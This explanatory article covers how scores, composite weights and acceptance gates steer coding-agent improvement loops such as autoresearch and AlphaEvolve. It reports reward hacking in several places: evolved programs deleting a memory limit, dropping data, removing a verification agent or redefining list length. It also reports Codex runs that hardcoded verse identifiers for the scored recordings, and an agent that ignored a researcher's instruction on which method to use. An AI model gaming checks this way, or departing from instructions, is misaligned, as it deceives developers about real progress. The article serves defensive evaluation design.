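# Proxy metrics and reward design when a coding agent improves software against a benchmark

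## How a coding agent improves software against a score

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. Developers can give it a benchmark and let it work unsupervised on a piece of software. The agent edits the software, a program called the evaluator runs and scores the result, and a rule determines whether the edit is kept. Then the agent tries again, often hundreds of times. This cycle is called an improvement loop, and its primary score is the benchmark result the developer mainly wants to raise.

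The primary score only approximates what the developer wants. A faster program may give wrong answers, and a program that passes every test may fail on the next input. Someone tuning software by hand will usually notice when a gain looks absurd, but an agent left to optimize the score overnight has no such check unless somebody builds one.

### One round of autoresearch

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released the best-known improvement loop, *autoresearch*, in March 2026. In it, a coding agent improves a short script that trains a small language model. The project has three main files (Karpathy, 2026). The agent edits only `train.py`, which contains the model, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights) and the training code. It is not allowed to change `prepare.py`, which prepares the data and computes the score. The human writes `program.md`, a page of instructions in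 plain English.

A modified copy for Apple computers, also called *autoresearch*, has an instruction file that sets out each round:

1. The agent looks at the current code, thinks of a change, makes it in `train.py` and saves the new version in Git, a version-control system.
2. It runs the script. Training stops after five minutes, whatever the change was.
3. The evaluation code measures how well the newly trained model predicts a fixed set of validation text.
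4. The agent adds a line to a log, with the score, the memory used, a short description of the idea and the status "keep", "discard" or "crash".
5. If the score improved, the new version becomes the starting point for the next round. Otherwise the agent resets the code to the previous version.

The time limit allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. It also makes very different changes comparable. For example, a bigger model may learn more from each training step, but it completes fewer steps in five minutes. However, results from different machines are not comparable.

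Kahn (2026) reported in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. This speedup is more informative than the number of improvements because the agent had tuned its changes only on a smaller model.

The score itself is validation bits per byte, or val_bpb. A language model cuts text into tokens, which are chunks of a few characters, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, in units called nats. *AutoScientists* (2026), a study of agent teams working on the same task, gives the formula:

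val_bpb = total nats / (ln 2 × total bytes)

The factor ln 2 converts nats to bits. A value of 1 means that the model assigned each byte a probability of one half, on geometric average, and lower is better. Dividing by bytes keeps models with different token lengths comparable. The agent teams lowered the figure from 0.99476 to 0.97769.

### What the agent may change

The agent can also edit software other than a training script. In *Agentic-imodels* (2026), it edits a single file containing a regression model, and the evaluator returns two metrics. In other loops, the agent edits an agent harness, which may be its own. A harness is the prompts, tools, rules and control code that turn a language model into an agent.

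Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, distinguish changing a program from changing the agent that writes programs. A bad edit to a program affects only that program, but a bad edit to the agent's harness affects every task the agent takes on afterwards and is harder for the developer to trace and reverse. Zhou and colleagues therefore want evidence from later tasks before they conclude that an agent has improved.

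A score that steers a search also differs from a reward that trains a model. In *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), the loop looks much like Karpathy's, but each result also updates the weights of the language model that proposes the edits. This is reinforcement learning, and it can leave the model with lasting habits, good or bad. In a loop like Karpathy's, the agent's weights don't change. The score is used to choose which version of the file to keep, and it influences the agent only as text the agent reads. The small model inside `train.py` does get new weights in every run, but from its own training loss. The term "reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning, and researchers now use it for both settings. It means raising a score in a way that does not serve the score's purpose, though some studies count any gain on visible tests that does not carry over to hidden tests, whatever the cause.

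### Supporting metrics and the acceptance gate

Most developers care about more than one number. Runtime, cost, memory and code complexity are typical supporting metrics, and a developer can reward them, enforce them as limits or just show them to the agent. The instruction file of the Apple version combines these approaches. Memory is a soft constraint, and the agent should also weigh complexity. An improvement of 0.001 in val_bpb is probably not worth 20 lines of awkward code, but the agent should certainly keep the same improvement if it came from deleting code. The agent can also let val_bpb get worse by less than 0.003 if training speed rises by more than 25%.

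The agent makes these judgments in words. Developers who want a mechanical rule often compute a composite score, usually a weighted sum of the primary score and the supporting metrics. The other common choice is a hard limit. For example, one task in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) is to train an image classifier quickly, and the evaluator rejects any run that misses a required accuracy, however fast it was.

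The acceptance gate is the rule that decides whether an edited version replaces the current one. A gate that keeps every version with a better score can accept useless changes, because training results vary with the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. *AutoScientists* measured a standard deviation of about 0.001 in val_bpb between seeds. Its agents kept one change worth 0.00042, less than half of that, but only after a second seed had confirmed it. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites a study of a similar training benchmark in which researchers ran unchanged code 693 times. They estimated that a check with one seed would count about one useless change in seven as an improvement, even with a minimum size for accepted gains.

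Some gates account for random variation in the score. The gate in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first measures how much the score varies between seeds when the agent has changed nothing. It then reruns the best candidates on fresh seeds and counts a gain only if it exceeds that noise by a set margin. Finally, it removes the agent's edits one at a time to find which of them produce the gain. These steps require extra runs. Other gates compare versions task by task to catch a regression, which is a task, category or property on which the new version does worse than the one it replaced.

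### Visible tests, held-out tests

Rerunning on new seeds exposes a lucky run but not overfitting, where a version fits the cases that the evaluator scores and the gain does not carry over to others. For example, *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) reports its autoresearch results on two held-out seeds, but on the same validation text that guided the search. To detect overfitting, developers need held-out tests, which are tests or data that they keep from the agent and use to check whether a gain is real. Visible tests are those whose results the agent receives while it works. The visible–hidden gap is the score on visible tests minus the score on held-out tests.

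*SPLICE* (2026), a study of automated search for better prompts, shows how a search can raise a score with almost no real improvement. On a sentiment-classification task, the starting prompt scored 54.0 on the validation data that guided the search, and the winning prompt scored 59.9. On separate test data, they scored 56.2 and 56.3. Without any cheating, the search had picked prompts that happened to suit the validation data.

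In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, gave the agent no access to the holdout data. Shin adapted Karpathy's loop to forecasting, with the agent writing code to combine 23 experts' forecasts of euro-area growth, using data up to 2016. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the search had ended, and scored each winner on them once. The table gives the forecast error as a fraction of the error of a plain average of the experts' forecasts, so a value below 1 means a smaller error than the average's.

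| Run | Experiments | Error on search data | Error on holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

All three runs looked successful during the search, but on the holdout the third did worse than the plain average, while the other two did better. The third run's failure was not apparent from its visible score, which was better than the first run's. However, the holdout covers only 36 quarters, and the first two runs' advantage over the plain average is not statistically significant.

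### How feedback reaches the agent

The evaluator may collect a lot of information about a candidate version but return very little of it to the agent. The least informative feedback is the decision to accept or reject the version. A total score also shows the size of the change, and sub-scores show which category or metric moved. A failure report identifies the case that failed and may include the expected answer. Logs contain whatever the program printed while it ran.

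In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used two benchmarks that give an agent different feedback. On machine-learning competitions, the agent receives a score and the terminal output. When it writes code for graphics processors, it learns whether the code compiled, whether the results were correct and how long they took. They also varied how much of this history the agent could still consult after many attempts. In all six combinations of model and benchmark, keeping a short summary of every attempt, with the option to reopen the full record, worked better than dropping the oldest attempts. In one combination, the resulting code was 19% faster. Richer feedback therefore helps an agent make legitimate progress, and a developer who reduces it to prevent gaming loses some of that progress.

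A loop can overfit to hidden tests even if the agent never reads them and learns only whether each edit passed the gate. If the gate uses those tests, the loop selects versions that suit them, and this selection can lead to overfitting over hundreds of rounds. Shin's rule of scoring the holdout once, after the search, prevents this.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a pattern found in statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know a later wording, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separated four mechanisms behind it:

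- **Regressional.** Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise. A reader in a forum thread opened by simonpure noticed that the last improvement in Karpathy's published plot was a change of random seed from 42 to 137.
- **Extremal.** Selection pushes the measure into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Shorter runtime goes with better code until an edit brings runtime close to zero by skipping the work.
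- **Causal.** Someone intervenes on the measure, or on something linked to it, and breaks the link to the goal. Well-tested code tends to have fewer bugs, but an agent that adds tests without checking any results raises test coverage and removes no bugs.
- **Adversarial.** Another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the measure. A coding agent that works for a high pass rate recognises the benchmark's inputs and returns stored answers.

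The first mechanism is unavoidable. If the measure is the goal plus random error, the candidate with the highest score will tend to have a lucky error, so its true quality is lower than its score suggests, though it may still be the best candidate. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply and often without warning.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure further is useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is distributed. The strong version becomes more likely when the distribution has a long tail, meaning that very large discrepancies are rare but not negligibly so. A benchmark with a loophole that gives a worthless program an enormous score has this kind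 of discrepancy.

### Why a hackable score need not fail

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea a formal definition. They consider policies, which are rules for choosing actions, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected value of policy π under two reward functions, the true one and a proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

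J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth 2 together. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is incomplete but unhackable, because the kitchen is not worth enough to reverse any difference in the proxy's score.

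Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A policy's value is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state, and stochastic policies can shift those frequencies slightly in any direction. In all other cases, some shift therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current state and action, and a set of policies that allows such small shifts.

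An improvement loop does not have to go wrong. A loop like Karpathy's compares hundreds of distinct programs, and Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, though the benchmark in use may not be one. More importantly, a proxy is hackable under their definition if it misranks any pair of policies, however unlikely a search is to reach them. Even harmless pairs count, such as one in which an excellent program scores poorly and the search would never find it. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They advise restricting the available policies or limiting the optimisation, which for a loop means restricting what the agent may edit or how long it runs.

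*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and proposes a threshold instead. Under this alternative, as restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a proxy that correlates with the true reward is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than a reference policy. For a loop, the natural reference is the program before the agent began. This test is closer to what a developer worries about, but it is lenient, because a loop could still pass if most of its apparent gain came from gaming.

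Under either definition, a developer can't assume from good early rounds that later ones will also go well. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) warns of the same divergence in software work.

### Four kinds of failure

The variants of Goodhart's law explain why a score diverges from the goal. When repairing an agent's improvement loop, it is more useful to ask what the agent's edit did, because the remedy depends on the kind of edit.

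The agent may edit the code so that it tampers with the measurement, for instance by printing a better score than the program earned or reporting a false runtime. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents* counters this by taking all measurements outside the code the agent can edit. This does not prevent a second failure, memorising the scored cases. The evaluator then runs as intended and the program returns the right answers, but only for those cases. The prompt in *Agentic-imodels* tells the agent not to do this. Held-out tests can show whether the agent complied.

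The third failure is trading one goal for another when the developer would have refused the trade. The Apple version's trade is not a failure in this sense, because it deliberately allows a slightly worse val_bpb in return for much faster training. Sub-scores would reveal an unwanted trade that a single total can easily hide.

Damage to something nobody measures is the hardest to find, because held-out tests of the same kind also miss it. Shin told the agent to tune one forecasting method and not to combine it with others. In the second run, the agent abandoned that method for a ranking-based combination of its own, and that run had the lowest error on both the search data and the holdout. Shin discovered the switch by reading the log.

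## Composite scores in evolutionary program search: how weights decide what improves

The weights in a composite score determine in advance which trade-offs an improvement loop will accept. If a second of runtime counts as much as a percentage point of accuracy, the loop keeps a program that loses half a point and runs a second faster, even if the developer would have rejected that trade-off. Developers regularly have to set such weights in AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, and OpenEvolve, an open-source program built on the same ideas.

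### How a score chooses the next parent

AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, whereas Karpathy's loop keeps one current version and edits it. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model "mutates" some of the better-performing programs, called parents, into new candidates, which the evaluator scores. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a project to speed up computation on encrypted data, only correct programs with top scores go back into the population.

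A search that always edits the single best program tends to get stuck. Both systems therefore preserve variety with an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into a grid by features such as code length. Each cell of the grid holds at most one program. A round of OpenEvolve goes roughly like this:

1. OpenEvolve samples a parent. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, set it to draw on its best programs about 70% of the time and to explore more widely otherwise.
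2. It writes a prompt that contains the parent's code and, as *GAE* (2026) describes, several other high-scoring programs.
3. The language model returns an edited program, and the evaluator scores it.
4. OpenEvolve finds the grid cell that matches the new program's features. If the cell already holds a program, the new one replaces it only if its combined score is higher, as *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) explains.

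OpenEvolve runs several such populations, called islands, which occasionally exchange their best programs.

The composite score affects which programs survive, which become parents and which are given to the model as good examples. The model also receives the scores as text. *Scoring approaches*, in Google Cloud's AlphaEvolve developer guide, recommends rescaling very small scores because a model may miss the tenfold difference between 1e-7 and 1e-8.

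AlphaEvolve can also use several scores at once. According to Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, the database then keeps the best program for each metric and picks parents that are strong on different metrics. Every metric the evaluator returns as a score influences this selection, so a developer who only wants to monitor a metric should record it elsewhere. OpenEvolve's documentation advertises "Automatic Pareto optimization" for multiple goals, but Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Barbarians at the Gate* that they had to supply a single metric.

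### Google's advice on combining metrics

Google Cloud recommends that developers start with a weighted sum:

score = w₁A − w₂L − w₃M

Here A is a metric to raise, such as accuracy, and L and M are metrics to lower, such as latency and memory use. AlphaEvolve always maximises the score, so the evaluator subtracts the metrics that should be lower. The guide recommends sums over ratios such as A/(L × M), which can change wildly when the denominator is small.

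The metrics also need comparable scales. Suppose a program has an accuracy of 0.80 and a latency of 200 milliseconds, and both weights are 1. Cutting latency by one millisecond adds 1 to the score, while raising accuracy to a perfect 1.00 would add only 0.2. Google Cloud suggests dividing each metric by its value in the starting program, so that they all start at 1.0. The one-millisecond cut then adds 0.005, and perfect accuracy would add 0.25.

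Once each metric is divided by its starting value, its weight sets how much a proportional change adds to the composite score, which is easier to think about. This can still give odd results. If a program starts with a pass rate of 2%, every further two percentage points add 1.0 to the normalised metric, and the pass rate may dominate the score.

Correctness should not be a term in the weighted sum. Google Cloud's guide recommends giving a wrong or infeasible program a failure score "regardless of how fast or cheap it is" and calls this the main defence against gaming. However, the guide's page on evaluators, *Evaluator implementation patterns*, recommends partial credit, so a program that passes four of five tests should score 0.8, because rejecting it outright would hide that it is nearly right. The page even recommends soft penalties for hard system constraints.

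These recommendations conflict if partial credit and speed are added together. Suppose the score is the share of tests passed plus half the program's speed relative to the starting version. A correct program at the original speed scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A program that fails one test in five but runs twice as fast scores 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8, so the broken program ranks higher. A developer can avoid this by giving partial credit for tests and counting speed only when every test passes.

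Partial credit is useful because a failed program may contain a good idea. In one run by Cheng and colleagues, OpenEvolve repaired a candidate that had hit a 600-second time limit. The repaired version took 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run.

The alternative to a weighted sum is to compare programs metric by metric. One program dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of programs that no other program dominates. Suppose program A has an accuracy of 0.95 and takes 120 milliseconds, B has 0.90 and takes 60, and C has 0.89 and takes 80. B dominates C. A and B are both on the frontier because each beats the other on one metric.

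If memory becomes a third metric and C uses the least, C joins the frontier, although it is still less accurate and slower than B. With each further metric, more mediocre programs join in this way, until almost no program dominates another and the search loses direction. Google Cloud therefore recommends three to five metrics at most.

The developer usually ships one program, so they still have to choose one from the frontier. But they can look at the tradeoffs the search found before deciding, and don't have to weight the metrics in advance. Another way to trace the frontier is to fix a limit for one metric, optimize the other, and repeat this at several limits.

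### Easy sub-scores and affordable penalties

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* lists ways AlphaEvolve can raise a score without doing what the developer wanted. If the score is a weighted sum of three sub-scores, AlphaEvolve may improve only the one that is easiest to raise. The document recommends lowering that sub-score's weight, which may take two or three trial runs. The right weights therefore depend partly on how easily the search can raise each sub-score, which the developer can't know in advance.

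A search may also break a constraint because doing so raises the score. Suppose a scheduling program loses 2 points for each missed deadline but gains 3 from the computing cost it saves. Each missed deadline then raises its score by 1. Google Cloud recommends a much larger penalty and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that such solutions are invalid. This statement may discourage the model from trying them, but the evaluator still gives a higher score to any program that gains more from breaking the rule than it loses in penalties. With a hard condition, no saving can make up for breaking the constraint.

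The other risk the guide names is that a program exploits the evaluator, for instance through floating-point errors or leaked test data. Google Cloud suggests fixing random seeds, checking the winners on held-out data and hiding the scoring code from the model. A program that finishes in microseconds probably has a hard-coded answer.

Sometimes a developer needs an extra term even though there is only one goal. A game-playing program may win six matches in a tournament, and so may fifty of its variants. The number of wins then gives the search no way to tell which variant is closest to a seventh. Google Cloud proposes a tie-breaker:

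score = matches won + w × (points scored / points possible)

The guide sets w below 1. The table compares a program that has more wins with one that collects more points.

| Program | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 wins, 0.9 of the points | 5.45 | 7.7 |
| 6 wins, 0.4 of the points | 6.2 | 7.2 |

At w = 3, the program with fewer wins scores higher. The two programs differ by one win and by half of the available points, so their order flips at w = 2. A weight of 1.5 ranks this pair correctly but misranks others, which a developer who tested only this pair could miss. For example, five wins with all the points score 6.5, while six wins with a fifth of the points score 6.3. Only a weight below 1 ensures that the program with more wins always scores higher, because the share of points can never differ by more than 1.

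This guarantee works because wins are counted in whole numbers. Accuracy, cost and most other primary scores can change by tiny amounts, so with any positive weight on a second metric, a gain in that metric can outweigh a small enough loss in the primary score. The developer can only decide how large a loss to allow.

### Hit rate against runtime: the Berkeley SQL case

Cheng and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, tested OpenEvolve and two similar systems on ten problems from research on computer systems. One involves database queries that call a language model once for each row of a table. If consecutive prompts begin with the same text, the server can reuse some of its earlier work. An algorithm can reorder the rows and columns to make this happen more often, but the reordering also takes time. Cheng and colleagues scored each algorithm with

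score = 0.95 × hit rate + 0.05 / (1 + runtime)

where the hit rate is the share of prompt text that the server can reuse.

Suppose a new algorithm cuts the runtime from 3 to 1. The second term rises from 0.05/4 = 0.0125 to 0.05/2 = 0.025, a gain of 0.0125. A drop in hit rate of about 0.013 (0.0125/0.95) would cancel that gain. The search will therefore accept this speed-up if it lowers the hit rate by one percentage point, but reject it if it lowers the hit rate by two.

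The score gained from a speedup also depends on the program's initial runtime. Cutting runtime from 99 to 33 is also a threefold speedup, but it adds only about 0.001 to the score, so making a slow program moderately fast raises the score only slightly.

The paper's text describes this formula as an "equally weighted average" of hit rate and runtime, but the weights in the formula are unequal. The description fits the earlier paper, in which Cheng and colleagues printed the same formula with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. With those weights, cutting runtime from 3 to 1 adds 0.125 to the score, which offsets a loss of 0.25 in hit rate, 19 times the loss it offsets with the unequal weights. Both papers report the same models, cost and milestones for this case, so they probably describe the same run, but it is unclear which weights that run used.

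The following table applies both versions to four invented programs.

| Program | Hit rate | Runtime | Total, weights 0.95 and 0.05 | Total, weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 0.700 | 3 | 0.678 | 0.475 |
| Faster | 0.700 | 1 | 0.690 | 0.600 |
| Better hit rate | 0.713 | 3 | 0.690 | 0.482 |
| Much faster, worse hit rate | 0.690 | 0.45 | 0.690 | 0.690 |

With the unequal weights, three different programs reach the same total, so someone who sees only the rise from 0.678 to 0.690 can't tell whether the hit rate went up, stayed the same or fell. With equal weights, the program with the worst hit rate gets the highest total by a wide margin.

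In the Berkeley run, the total score rose mainly because of speed. The final program reordered tables about three times as fast as the published algorithm the search started from, at a similar hit rate. By iteration 32, the search had traded some hit rate for speed by using a method that grouped matching values less accurately, but later versions recovered the lost hit rate.

A higher hit rate reduces the time and cost of running the language model, but the reordering also takes time. It may be better to have the evaluator estimate the total time for a query, including both steps, than to adjust the weights. Both effects would then be measured in the same unit, and the developer would not need to guess how much weight to give each. This is harder when the goals have no common unit, such as speed and readable code.

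### A faster program with the same balance

The best-known Berkeley result has a similar pattern. Some large language models consist of many sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A company that runs such a model spreads the experts over many graphics processors (GPUs) and copies the popular ones. When demand shifts, an algorithm must quickly compute a new placement. Cheng and colleagues scored candidate algorithms by the equally weighted average of load balance and a normalised runtime term. They defined balance as the average load per GPU divided by the highest load.

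The open-source starting program took 693 milliseconds and reached a balance of 0.66. A proprietary version from a leading AI lab took 19.5 milliseconds to reach the same balance. ShinkaEvolve, another open-source system, found a program that took 1.51 milliseconds, 13 times faster than the proprietary one, at a similar balance.

This is a real improvement in runtime, though how much the saved 18 milliseconds matter depends on how often the operator recomputes the placement. The higher total does not reflect more evenly used hardware. Balance is still 0.66, which means that the busiest GPU carries about one and a half times the average load. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they struggled to decide how to weight balance against runtime.

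The case also illustrates an advantage of keeping a population. The winning program assigns experts in a zigzag pattern, and early versions of this idea sometimes made the balance worse. The large gains came only after the search applied the pattern to several stages of the algorithm. A loop that keeps only immediate improvements might have discarded the idea.

In the same project, a language model reached a high load balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. Cheng and colleagues fixed this with a hard condition that every expert must have at least one copy. Other searches found different shortcuts:

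- **Model placement.** A program deleted the variable that held the GPU memory limit, caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit.
- **Data transfer.** A program that had to broadcast data between clouds left out some of the data and appeared to cut costs by 90%.
- **Teams of agents.** The score fell with every failure that an automated reviewer found in a team of software-writing agents, including failures of verification. The search removed the agent that did the verifying. The team's success rate on programming tasks had risen from 40% to 53% in an earlier version, but it was only 30% in this one.

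The first two shortcuts were possible because the model could rewrite the whole file. Cheng and colleagues observed more frequent and subtler reward hacking with full rewrites than with edits to a marked section. They recommend starting with limited edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. Limited edits may, however, miss good programs that need a different structure.

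They also recommend that the evaluator use varied test cases, give the same program the same score each time and include adversarial tests. They suggest a separate validation set and a penalty for long code, which makes programs less likely to store answers. Google Cloud likewise asks for deterministic scores. Later researchers tested whether the evolved systems programs hold up on other workloads.

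More detailed feedback did not always help. In a task about renting cheap cloud machines that the provider can withdraw at any time, Cheng and colleagues varied the feedback the search received on each candidate. The resulting program saved 7.7% when the search received only the total cost, 13.0% when it also received the five worst scenarios, and 10.2% when it received a full breakdown of every scenario. They attribute the drop to overfitting.

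### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

A composite score can also decide which version of an agent gets to write the next one. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, let an agent edit its own code, ran each version on a set of benchmarks and stored the results. The version with the highest utility then wrote the next version. They defined utility as

U = w_score p_score + w_cost (1 − min(1, p_cost / $10)) + w_time (1 − min(1, p_time / 300 s))

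Here p_score is the benchmark score between 0 and 1, p_cost is the cost in dollars and p_time is the time in seconds. The weights are 0.5 for the score and 0.25 each for cost and time. If the agent exceeds the 300-second limit on a problem, a timeout penalty of τ = 0.5 applies:

U_final = U(1 − τ) if timed out, and U otherwise

Below the caps, saving one dollar or 30 seconds per problem adds 0.025 to the utility, as much as raising the benchmark score by five percentage points. An agent that becomes a dollar cheaper per problem can therefore score almost five percentage points lower and still count as better.

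The published results probably contain an example. The table estimates the utility of two successive versions by applying the formula to their averages, counting the four benchmarks equally and ignoring timeouts and the caps on individual problems.

| | Iteration 11 | Iteration 12 | Effect on utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean benchmark score | 0.615 | 0.593 | −0.011 |
| Cost per problem | $2.25 | $1.58 | +0.017 |
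| Time per problem | 129.6 s | 103.9 s | +0.021 |
| Estimated utility | 0.643 | 0.670 | +0.027 |

The newer agent, iteration 12, scored lower on average, but its utility was higher because it was cheaper and faster. By the same estimate, it also outranked iteration 14, even though it solved only 44% of the tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and iteration 14 solved 53%.

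This choice may have been reasonable, because Robeyns and colleagues wanted an agent that was cheap and fast as well as capable, and with only 50 questions in each of the two main benchmarks, small differences in accuracy may be noise. But their headline result, a rise from 17% to 53% on the SWE-Bench tasks, covers only one of the things the loop selected for.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, which newer models have long since overtaken. Fifteen iterations cost about $7,000. Cheng and colleagues cite another group's self-rewriting agent from the same year, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves stronger coding agents by changing its own code.

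### Better guidance or another target?

Google Cloud recommends sub-scores even for developers with a single goal, because they help AlphaEvolve search a large space of programs. Cheng and colleagues recommend combining signals such as correctness, efficiency and robustness because the total is then harder to game. But each sub-score in a sum is another number that the search can raise without advancing the developer's actual goal, and this is the first risk Google Cloud lists.

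An extra signal used as a hard condition can only exclude programs. Once a program meets the rule that every expert needs a copy, for example, it can't raise its score further through that rule. A reward or penalty included in a sum adds another way to raise the score. The penalty for verification failures was meant to improve the team of agents, but the search could also reduce the penalty by removing verification. Developers can therefore add hard conditions fairly freely, as long as valid programs still pass, but they should have a specific reason for each additional reward.

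One good reason to give partial credit is that the search would otherwise be stuck. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) quotes a conversation between a mathematician and the AlphaEvolve team about such a case. The problem was to cut a set of edges with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts) as possible. AlphaEvolve easily found the standard solution but then had no measure of progress toward a better one. The mathematician considered giving partial credit for cutting most of the edges, but warned that a 99% solution may look very different from a complete one. The team suggested a high penalty for missed edges, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions and still prefer complete ones.

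This is the same problem as with the tie-breaker, except that nobody could prove that a higher partial score meant the search was closer to a solution. A partial score may steer the search towards near-misses that no small change can turn into solutions.

Developers can also use an expert's judgments to help set the weights. Google Cloud describes a method for goals that an expert can judge but not write down as a formula. The expert picks the better program in many pairs, and the developer fits a statistical model to these choices and uses it as the score. Cheng and colleagues propose something similar for future systems. The fitted score is still a proxy, and a search may reach programs unlike any the expert compared. Google Cloud advises against using a language model's direct judgment as the live score because it is slow, noisy and easy to hack.

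### Reviewing the evaluator before a run

The best account of how AlphaEvolve's users experience these problems is a study by Bäuerle and colleagues, in which eleven mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. Reward hacking was frequent, and one user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". AlphaEvolve could not edit the evaluation function, but in one case a program defined a new type of list and changed what its length meant.

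Bäuerle and colleagues at Google DeepMind added two checks to the interface. Users could first run the starting program and the evaluator in a sandbox and inspect the resulting scores and pictures. A critique agent, a language model prompted with a list of known loopholes, then reviewed the setup before the expensive search began. The researchers report that the agent was effective at finding common reward hacks and that users could correct their evaluators more quickly.

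New hacks still appeared during the runs. The researchers did not measure how many hacks the critique agent prevented, and they describe the evidence for their simple AI-based tools as limited. Users started a short experiment, watched what the search exploited, fixed the evaluator and started again. They faced no strict limits on computing costs, so this approach may be less practical for people who pay for every run.

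*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) uses a second agent to review candidate programs during the search and reject those that exploit the evaluator before they can enter the database and become parents. The reviewer can catch tricks that nobody predicted because it examines the programs themselves. But it has to review candidates throughout the run, and later programs can inherit any hack it misses.

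## The recitation-checker experiment: a failure report that printed the answers

An agent can easily game a score if its feedback contains the answers. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) accidentally leaked answers this way when they had two commercial coding agents build part of a real product. They then fixed the setup and ran the agents again, so the experiment covers the same task with and without the leak.

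### The task and its score

The product helps people memorise the Quran. A user sends a recording to a Telegram bot, and speech-recognition software turns it into Arabic text without vowel marks. The program then has to work out which verses the user recited and divide the transcript between them. If the recording contains something other than recitation, the program should abstain.

The researchers used 258 recordings from real users, of which 254 were recitations and 4 were not. They labelled each recording with the correct verses and the correct division. The score adds up three errors:

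score = detection error + split error + abstention error

Detection error is the share of recitations for which the program names the wrong verses. Split error is the share of words that it assigns to the wrong verse, and abstention error is the share of non-recitations that it treats as recitation. Lower scores are better, and the starting program scored 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 because it abstained on everything.

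The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent had three runs, each limited to 30 experiments or one hour. The loop worked like Karpathy's. The instructions told the agents to prefer the simpler of two equally good solutions and to stop after about 15 experiments without progress.

### Study 1: stored answers

In the first study, the evaluator scored every version on the full set of recordings, and the researchers held nothing back.

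| Run | Best score | Experiments | Lines of code | Hardcoded verse identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | 0.0875 | 13 | 202 | 0 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0852 | 12 | 292 | 0 |
| Claude 3 | 0.0621 | 13 | 341 | 0 |
| Codex 1 | 0.0061 | 30 | 456 | 39 |
| Codex 2 | 0.0101 | 16 | 387 | 19 |
| Codex 3 | 0.0050 | 22 | 486 | 41 |

Codex's average score was about eleven times better than Claude's (0.0071 against 0.0783), but all six runs arrived at the same basic algorithm, which standardizes spelling variants, uses short word sequences to find the likely chapter, and then aligns the transcript with the text of the Quran. After 13 experiments, by which point all the Claude runs had stopped, Codex scored 0.026 to 0.044 and Claude 0.062 to 0.088. Codex gained the rest of its lead later, by turning the remaining failures into special cases. One run stored a garbled transcript together with its verse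 identifier. Another merged two verses only if certain words were missing, a condition that suited a single recording.

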